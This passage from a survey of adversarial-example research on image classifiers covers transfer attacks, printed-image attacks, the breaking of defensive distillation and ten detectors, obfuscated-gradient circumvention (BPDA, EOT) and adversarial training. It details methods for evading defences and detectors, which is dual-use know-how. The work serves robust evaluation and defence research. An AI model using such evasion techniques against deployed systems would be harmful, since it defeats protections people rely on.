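The first target was a digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy. The team had trained it through MetaMind, an online service that kept the design and parameters hidden. Starting from 150 MNIST test images, they built a substitute that was only 81.20% accurate, but 84.24% of the adversarial examples it produced at ε = 0.3 fooled the target. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute was 67.00% accurate and the attack still succeeded 78.72% of the time. A substitute therefore needs to match the target's decision boundaries only roughly. Logistic regression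 substitutes, built with 800 queries each, produced adversarial examples that a model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94% of the time.

These figures show that hiding a model's parameters does not protect it, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers trained all three targets themselves on MNIST, an easy dataset, and allowed each pixel to change by 30% of its range. Amazon's model also turned out to be logistic regression, a linear classifier that would be especially vulnerable according to Goodfellow and colleagues' argument.

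Transfer also varied widely between types of model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, made adversarial digits for five types of model and tried each set on the other four. Of the examples made for logistic regression, 91.43% fooled a support vector machine and 87.42% fooled a decision tree. The deep network was the most resistant target, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on which model the examples were made for. The lowest figures partly reflect a weaker attack, because the changes made to fool decision trees had to be smaller than the others.

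The target model's size also limits the use of substitutes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that only a handful of companies could have trained a substitute for a model as large as GPT-3. But an attacker does not always need a substitute. By December 2016, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) had described an attack that queries the target directly and does not rely on transfer.

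### Photographs of printed images

A digital attack sets each pixel exactly, but photographing an image blurs, recolours and resamples it. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial examples still work after these changes. They made adversarial images to fool Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and printed them on an office printer. They photographed the pages with a handheld phone, in ordinary indoor light and from roughly straight on. Software cropped each image from the photographs and passed it to the classifier.

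Besides FGSM, Kurakin and colleagues tried two attacks that take many small steps. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM with a step of one grey level and resets any pixel value outside the budget to the budget's limit. The least-likely-class method works in the same way but moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. For each setting, they chose 102 images at random. The table gives the share that the classifier labelled correctly.

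| Attack and budget | Clean images, photographed | Attacked images, digital | Attacked images, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 16/255 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative, 16/255 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least likely class, 16/255 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 52.9% |
| Basic iterative, 4/255 | 63.7% | 12.7% | 48.0% |
| Least likely class, 4/255 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% |

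At the larger perturbation limit, FGSM examples fooled the network almost as often in photographs as in the original files. The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest attack on digital files but the weakest on photographed printouts. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce fine patterns that printing and photography destroy. They found the same order when they altered the files artificially. Changes in brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of those from the iterative methods. Some of the printed pictures also fooled a phone app that used a different model.

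The attacks were not adapted to the camera, so these results understate what a determined attacker could do. But the viewing conditions were easy. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the printed images seem to work only directly in front of the camera, with little variation in light, distance and angle. Later researchers attacked road signs and three-dimensional objects, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a dispute over whether such attacks would work on a moving car, whose position relative to a sign keeps changing.

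*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the printing experiment with six images, 113 photographs and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. This time the classifier labelled the photographs correctly if the attack ignored the printing step, even when the attack was FGSM. An attack that used the classifier's outputs on the photographed prints often reduced accuracy to zero. Whether an unmodified attack survives printing thus seems to depend on the equipment and the images, but an attacker who accounts for the printing process can still succeed.

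### How the linear explanation has held up

The iterative attacks did much better than FGSM on digital images, which could not happen if the loss were linear within the budget, because FGSM would then be the best possible ℓ∞ attack. Kurakin and colleagues also ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A budget of 2/255, less than 1% of the pixel range, halved the accuracy. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to 32/255, although the linear approximation predicts sixteen times the effect on the loss at that budget. The approximation is therefore good enough to find adversarial examples, but not the worst ones.

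*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a more direct objection to the linear explanation. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions and bends where they meet. The paper takes the linear explanation to predict that an image and its FGSM version lie in the same region. It found that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more bends than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the explanation. That is too strong, because the small effects can still add up across many regions if the slopes in them are similar. When Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the class scores along the FGSM direction for one digit, the scores followed long, nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers were stable over a wide range of ε. The extra bends are still hard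 to reconcile with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

The arithmetic shows that an aligned change can have up to √n times the effect of a random one, but whether that flips the label depends on the margin. A linear classifier with small enough weights, or large enough margins, would be robust in any number of dimensions. High dimension and linearity make the vulnerability possible, but they do not explain why training produces models whose margins are so small compared with their weights.

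Evidence from less linear models is also incomplete. With ε = 0.25, FGSM raised a shallow RBF network's error on MNIST to 55.4%, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper models with enough non-linearity to resist attack, but could not train them to fit even the training data well, so they could not show that a less linear network would be both accurate and robust. They also acknowledged that their hypothesis did not account for all the errors that different models share.

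The idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets has less support. The scaled-up examples of Szegedy and colleagues already suggested that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point, and *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites later evidence that adversarial examples fill whole regions of the input space. It also describes a newer explanation, that adversarial examples arise from features of the data that help with prediction but that small changes can reverse.

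The claim that near-linearity is the primary cause has not held up well, but several parts of the argument have. Many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output, even in a linear model, and the effect of random noise is a poor guide to the effect of a deliberate change. Models trained on the same task learn similar enough functions for attacks to transfer between them. FGSM, applied in repeated small steps, became the basis of the standard attacks on image classifiers.

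## The first defences and how they were broken, 2015–2018

In late 2015, much of the team behind the saliency-map attack proposed a defence against it. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that distillation cut the attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. Within a year, two researchers at Berkeley had fooled the defended networks on every image they tried. By 2018, more than a dozen other defences had failed in much the same way.

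### Defensive distillation

Distillation compresses a large network into a small one by training the small network on the large one's output probabilities, called soft labels, instead of on plain class labels. Soft labels carry extra information. A badly written 7 might get a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", from which the second network can learn that this digit also resembles a 1. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and hoped that soft labels would make the second one respond more smoothly to small changes in the input.

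The method depends on a temperature T, which divides every score before the network turns scores into probabilities:

p_i(x) = exp(z_i(x)/T) / Σ exp(z_j(x)/T), where j runs over all classes.

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Scores of 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and −1.0 for ship give the cat a probability of 0.81 at T = 1, but only 0.34 at T = 100. Defensive distillation has four steps:

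1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

At T = 100, the saliency-map attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points on either dataset. The gradients the attack relies on shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, which Papernot and colleagues took as a sign that the network had become smoother. They also argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker who knew about it could adapt. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that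 the defence also stopped FGSM.

### Why the gradients vanished

That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gave a different explanation for the tiny gradients. Training at T = 100 divides all of a network's scores by 100, so the network learns scores about 100 times larger to compensate. The scores stay large when the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

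Suppose the cat picture's scores are multiplied by 100, to 410, 260 and −100. The probability of "dog" is now about e⁻¹⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁶⁵. The 32-bit numbers these networks use cannot represent anything that small, so the computer rounds it to zero and rounds the probability of "cat" to one. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow. But the multiplication does not change which score is highest, so every image that fooled the network before still fools it afterwards.

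An attacker can fix this by dividing the scores by T again when computing the gradient. With this and two smaller changes, the saliency-map attack made a distilled network assign 96.4% of MNIST digits to a chosen wrong class, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

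Attackers could also succeed without the network's gradients. Papernot and colleagues got past distillation with their substitute-model attack, and they introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences like it. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concluded that transfer can defeat any defence that hides gradients without correcting the wrong predictions. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) broke distillation with an attack that uses only the label a model outputs, so masking has no effect on it. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposed a revised version of the defence and acknowledged that the original had masked gradients instead of reducing the model's errors.

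### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner next designed an attack that avoids the problem altogether, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Like the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, it looks for a small change that produces a chosen wrong class t, but it replaces the loss with a function of the raw scores:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′), with every pixel value between 0 and 1, where

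f(x′) = max( max z_j(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ), and j runs over all classes except t.

With κ = 0, f is the strongest rival class's lead over the target class, and it is zero once the target is ahead. If the target for the cat picture is "dog", f starts at 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5. Once "dog" leads, f cannot fall further, so the attack can reduce the total only by making the change smaller. Setting κ above zero makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, which gives a high-confidence adversarial example.

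Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on MNIST. With a random target class, the version above succeeded every time, while the same difference computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. The raw scores change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, whereas probabilities hardly move at first and then change very fast. With probabilities, a value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when it makes the search ignore the size of the change to the image.

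The attack simplifies the search by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, so w can take any value. It also finds a suitable c by repeatedly narrowing the range of candidates.

The attack has versions for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and the number of changed pixels, and all three succeeded on every distilled network and image tested. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 change needed to reach the easiest wrong class rose from 0.17 on an ordinary network to 0.36 on a distilled one. Distillation may have helped a little, but 0.36 is still below the budget of 0.5 that is now standard. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 made the saliency-map attack fail more often but had no effect on the size of the change that the new attack needed (a correlation of −0.05).

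In a second test, Carlini and Wagner made high-confidence examples on an ordinary network with κ = 40, and nearly all of them also fooled a distilled one. They recommended this test for any new defence because it works even if the defended model gives no usable gradient.

### Ten ways to detect an attack

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against white-box attackers, gray-box attackers, and attackers who did not know about the detector.

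Three detectors used a neural network trained to recognise adversarial examples. Two of these caught at least 98% of attacked MNIST digits when the attacker ignored them. To get past a separate detection network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single model with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score is highest exactly when the detector flags the input. They ran their usual attack on this model with an ordinary class as the target, so any success fooled both the classifier and the detector. The attack always succeeded, and the average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. The third network, which examined the classifier's inner layers on CIFAR-10, had caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Even when the attacker was unaware of it, it caught only 81% of examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, with false alarms on 28% of normal images.

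Three more defences relied on principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. One exploited the finding that adversarial digits make more use of the least important patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always black until an attack alters them slightly, and found that it disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another defence kept only the most important patterns, but the resulting classifier was easier to fool than an undefended convolutional network. The third, a detector that analysed the network's inner layers, caught 62% of attacked digits with a false alarm rate of 37%.

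Two detectors used other statistical tests. One compared whole sets of images but could not distinguish 100 attacked digits from 100 normal ones. The other measured how closely an image's features resembled those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, it rated 80% of adversarial images as more typical than their originals. It worked better on MNIST, where an attacker who knew about it needed an average change of 3.81, which was large enough for people to start noticing.

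The last two detectors altered the image or the network and checked whether the prediction changed. Blurring the image amounts to adding one more layer to the network, so an attacker can include the blur in the gradient calculation, and the change needed to fool the network did not grow. Randomly switching off units was the best defence of the ten. It would have looked robust after Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack, when the detector still caught 60% of the examples. That attack failed because the detector's measure of uncertainty used probabilities, which caused the same scaling problem as before. They then required the target class to have the highest raw score in many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took a change about five times larger than usual, though still an invisible one.

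Most of the detectors' designers had relied on weak attacks such as FGSM, and several had tested only on MNIST. Few had seriously tried to evade their own detector, and seven of the ten detectors had no public code. Carlini and Wagner asked future designers to try to evade their own detectors, release their code, and report false alarms as well as detections.

### Three kinds of gradient masking

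By 2018 strong iterative attacks had become the standard test for defences, and some new defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They distinguish three kinds and give a technique for overcoming each.

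**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds pixel values to multiples of 32 before classification. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the computed gradient is zero, although a larger increase would change the result. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence when computing the model's output but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. If the preprocessing step g leaves the image nearly unchanged, the simplest substitute is a function that does nothing at all:

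∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Using the substitute to compute the output as well works much worse or not at all, because the attacker is then targeting a different model.

Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to make networks less linear, because Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, which BPDA reduced to 0%. They reported 80% when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, lower than for adversarial training alone.

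**Stochastic gradients** come from random choices made at each prediction. One ImageNet defence resized every image by a random amount and added random padding. A gradient computed for one size and position may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws t:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))].

The attacker thus finds a change that works for most random draws. The defence's designers had called an attack over many random patterns "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

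**Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defence runs a long loop of computations before classification. Defense-GAN, for example, uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. For every input, it searches for the z whose picture is closest and classifies that picture instead. Differentiating through the whole search gives useless gradients. Reparameterization avoids this by searching over z directly:

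minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c·loss(G(z)).

The reparameterization attack by Athalye and colleagues produces an adversarial image that Defense-GAN's generator can already make, so a perfect search for the generator's closest match would leave it unchanged. Such images exist for every test digit, with changes about 1.5 times as large as on an undefended network. But the real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly and alters the image enough to spoil the attack, which therefore broke only an idealised version of the defence. Against the real one, Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of digits.

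| Defence | Dataset | Kind of masking | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, some also random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
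| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The figures do not rank the defences, because datasets and budgets differ. Cascade adversarial training, for example, was tested with only half the budget used for ordinary adversarial training. The designers of local intrinsic dimensionality offered it as a way to study and detect adversarial examples, not as a defence. High-confidence adversarial examples passed its detector as normal 97% of the time, even though they were made without taking the detector into account. Adversarial training was the only one of the nine with a substantial claim that the new attacks could not overturn.

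### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect gradient masking. In each, an attack fails when it should logically succeed.

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack can do everything that a single step can, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. Someone with full access can always ignore it and run the black-box attack. Examples transferred from another model had cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left 80%.
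- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a cat with a photograph of a dog, so success should reach 100%. Before the new attacks, an unlimited attack had fooled the strongest Defense-GAN model less than 5% of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an error, a working gradient search should have found one.
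- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one.

A defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs, so their absence does not prove that an evaluation is sound.

### Adaptive evaluation

Papernot and colleagues had tested distillation against attacks designed before it existed. Athalye and colleagues ask for an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and no restriction except the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack, much as they would need fresh test data after tuning a model on the old test set. A defence that only slows a successful attack, say from one second to ten, does not count as robust.

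They also recommend running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both breaks 70 images, so robust accuracy is at most 30%.

Carlini and colleagues turned such advice into a checklist in 2019, but warned that a useless defence could pass every item and that some of the strongest defences did not pass them all. Researchers still use the checklist. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites it as the reason for testing with AutoAttack. But a fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence being tested, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) had to design new attacks for thirteen later defences.

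### Are these attackers realistic?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted that the contest between attacks and defences had much to do with security. They objected, among other things, that it could be too pessimistic to assume an attacker who knows everything. A social media site that filters prohibited pictures, for example, does not publish its model or training data, and it may ban a user after the first attempt.

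Carlini and Wagner had already defended the assumption in 2016 as "conservative and realistic", because an attacker can train a substitute and transfer the attack. Athalye and colleagues would let a defender keep some things secret, but they argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker query the network and know its design and training method. The evidence on gradient masking supports the assumption, since attackers without the model's gradients also broke distillation and weakened thermometer encoding. The argument is weaker for a site that bans users quickly, because an attacker cannot collect many labels there and would need similar data from elsewhere.

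The order in which the attacker and defender move also matters. Any fixed attack method produces examples with a recognisable pattern, and a defender who has seen them can train a detector on that pattern. The detectors that caught 98% of careless attacks might be useful then, as retrained spam filters are. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that had been published and then broken, and they think clearer rules might have prevented some of this cycle.

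Their main objection, however, is to the limit on the size of the change. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need to make an invisible change and found none. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, since viewers will put up with it, and someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. To show what a norm leaves out, they took the best adversarially trained MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit, and changed only the background around each digit. The digits stayed legible, but accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle fooled the network after a median of six tries. An attacker could also submit unaltered images until the model got one wrong, and defences that reduce clean accuracy make this easier.

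Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate passage of the paper. He thought ordinary test error was a poor guide to security, because security also depends on how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and transfer it to other models. FGSM examples make up a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet an attacker can produce one on demand. He also defended work on small changes as basic research into how networks fail, which might help security later.

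## Adversarial training and what it costs, 2017–2020

Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018, adversarial training held up best. This method attacks the network throughout training and trains it on the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this with FGSM in 2014, but the resulting networks failed against multi-step attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained against a stronger attack and stated exactly what problem the training is meant to solve.

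### The min–max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss anywhere within the attacker's budget:

minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of max loss(θ, x + δ, y), where δ runs over all changes with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. A low inner maximum amounts to a guarantee for that image. If the cross-entropy loss stays below 0.69 everywhere within the budget, for example, the correct class always has a probability above one half, so no permitted change can alter the label. In the nested problem that Globerson and Roweis posed in 2006, the worst case was easy to find because the classifier was linear. For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum in reasonable time, so Mądry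 and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α·sign(∇L(xᵗ)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues with a random starting point. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 8 grey levels and the attack took seven steps of 2 levels each. One training step then runs as follows:

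1. Take a batch of training images and shift every pixel value by a random amount of up to 8 levels.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, move each value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and apply Π.
3. Repeat this until the attack has taken seven steps.
4. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the attacked images, with their original labels, with respect to the network's parameters, and update the parameters once.

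Suppose the random shift moves a pixel value from 100 to 105 and the gradient is positive for the first two steps. The value moves to 107 and then to 109, which Π resets to 108, the edge of the budget. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step lowers the value to 106.

Each update needs eight gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training. The last step treats the attacked image as fixed, even though changing the parameters would change the best attack. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network under PGD, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

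### Why training gives no guarantee

The loss of a deep network has many peaks within the perturbation budget, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the inner maximum. If PGD reaches 0.4 on an image and the highest peak is 2.0, the image looks nearly solved during training even though an adversarial example still exists.

Mądry and colleagues argued that this rarely matters in practice. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks it found were far apart but had almost the same height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture has never been proved, and it does not cover attacks that ignore gradients. Low loss on the training images is also poor evidence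 of low loss on new ones, and this gap turned out to be the larger problem.

Adversarial training also needs a bigger network than ordinary training does. A boundary that keeps the whole box around each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. For CIFAR-10, they made the layers of a standard network ten times wider.

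### The original results and later tests

The table shows accuracy under attacks of increasing strength. The last row comes from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack and ran it on the released networks.

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
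| PGD, as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack in 2017 | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| AutoAttack, 2020 | 88.5% | 44.0% |

Three years of better attacks lowered each figure by less than two percentage points, whereas most of the defences in the previous section fell to zero or close to it. However, the AutoAttack component that uses no gradients cut the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack left it at 90.57%. So the network masks its gradients a little, and the conjecture about PGD doesn't cover attacks that use no gradients.

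Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". An attacker could fool the network on more than half of the test images, and adversarial training had lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

### TRADES

The min–max loss gives no direct control over this drop. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the errors under attack into two parts:

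robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural errors are images that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary errors are images that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this split, TRADES, has one term for each part:

minimise over θ: the average of loss(f(x), y) + β·max D(f(x), f(x′)), where x′ runs over all images within the budget.

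Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and D measures how far two lists differ (in practice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards giving the same answer to the clean and the attacked image, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The second term does not use the label, which later made it easy to add unlabelled images. During training, PGD creates the attacked image by maximizing D. It has to start from a slightly shifted image because D is at its minimum at x, where its gradient is zero.

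The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. For a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and then 81.7%, and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and then 50.6%. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, the same increase in β lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. AutoAttack later lowered the TRADES figure to 53.08%.

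### Robust overfitting

Much of that nine-point advantage had a simpler source. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks lose robust accuracy on test images if they train too long, whereas deep networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, in which the size of the parameter updates drops sharply after 100 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

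They saw the same decline on every dataset they tried and named it robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4%. On ImageNet, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% when they continued training published models.

TRADES had the same problem, and its reported result came from a network saved before the decline. When Rice and colleagues also stopped plain PGD training at its best point, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy with the same attack and type of network, slightly above TRADES. AutoAttack also puts their released network slightly ahead, at 53.42% to 53.08%, though the two networks differ in size. Using test images to choose the stopping point is a form of cheating, but it made little difference here. In a smaller network, choosing it with 1,000 images set aside from the training data lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points.

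Rice and colleagues then tried the usual remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large weights, masking out part of each image, and blending pairs of images, but none beat early stopping. Wider networks were more robust, but the gap between their best and final robust accuracy remained. Only additional unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, brought a clear gain in robust accuracy, from 53.1% to 59.8%. Researchers were still looking for a remedy five years later, when *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) attributed the problem to training methods that do not allow for the statistical error of a finite sample.

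### Single-step training and its sudden failure

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing time. The original CIFAR-10 recipe takes about 83 hours on one graphics card, according to Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) in *Fast is better than free*. They went back to FGSM and gave it a random start. Their method shifts every pixel value by a random amount within the budget, takes a single step of 1.25ε, and moves the result back into the budget. Combined with standard tricks for fast training, it produced a network with 46.06% robust accuracy in 12 minutes. Exact verification, feasible only for small MNIST networks, confirmed that the robustness was real. At a budget of 0.1, it certified 96.8% of test images for a single-step network and 96.7% for a PGD-trained one.

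With the same tricks, PGD training took 69 minutes, so most of the time saved came from the tricks. PGD training also reached 50.69% robust accuracy, more than four points above the single-step method. The claim that the two methods are equally good is therefore too generous.

Single-step training can also fail abruptly. Without the random start, Wong and colleagues' network ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a collapse around the 23rd pass through the data, when accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

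FGSM finds the worst point within the budget only if the loss is close to linear there. During the collapse, the loss surface becomes curved so that the gradient at the image no longer points towards adversarial examples. FGSM then finds a harmless point, so the training loss is low and training does not correct the problem. In effect, the network has learned to mask its gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse in a network with one convolutional layer, so it does not require depth.

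Researchers disagreed from the beginning about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it exposed the network to a wider variety of changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD change to the corners of the budget, which removed the variety, and robust accuracy stayed about the same (50.6% against 50.5%). They argued that the random start merely makes the average change smaller, which keeps the linear approximation accurate. When they stopped both early, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 did about as well as FGSM with the random start (45.35% against 45.60%). *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed instead that the random start lets the network recover from small collapses. Plain FGSM training also survived when a few batches of PGD followed each collapse.

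In any case the random start only postpones the trouble. It stopped working at a budget of 10/255. Even at 8/255, *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, rewards the network for keeping its gradients parallel within the budget, as measured by

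the average of cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)), where η is a random change within the budget.

The value is 1 if the loss is linear and near 0 if the gradients are unrelated. GradAlign prevented the collapse at larger budgets too, but it needs extra gradient calculations, which use up part of the time saved.

By 2026 there were dozens of variants, and researchers were still studying the cause. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with FGSM changes of many sizes. The network, trained at 8/255, resisted changes of 6/255 but failed at 2/255, so it had learned to resist particular step sizes but remained vulnerable to sizes between them. Their method varies the step size and adapts it to the curvature of the loss, which it estimates from gradients that training already computes. They report that it prevented the collapse across datasets and network designs with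 a single setting.

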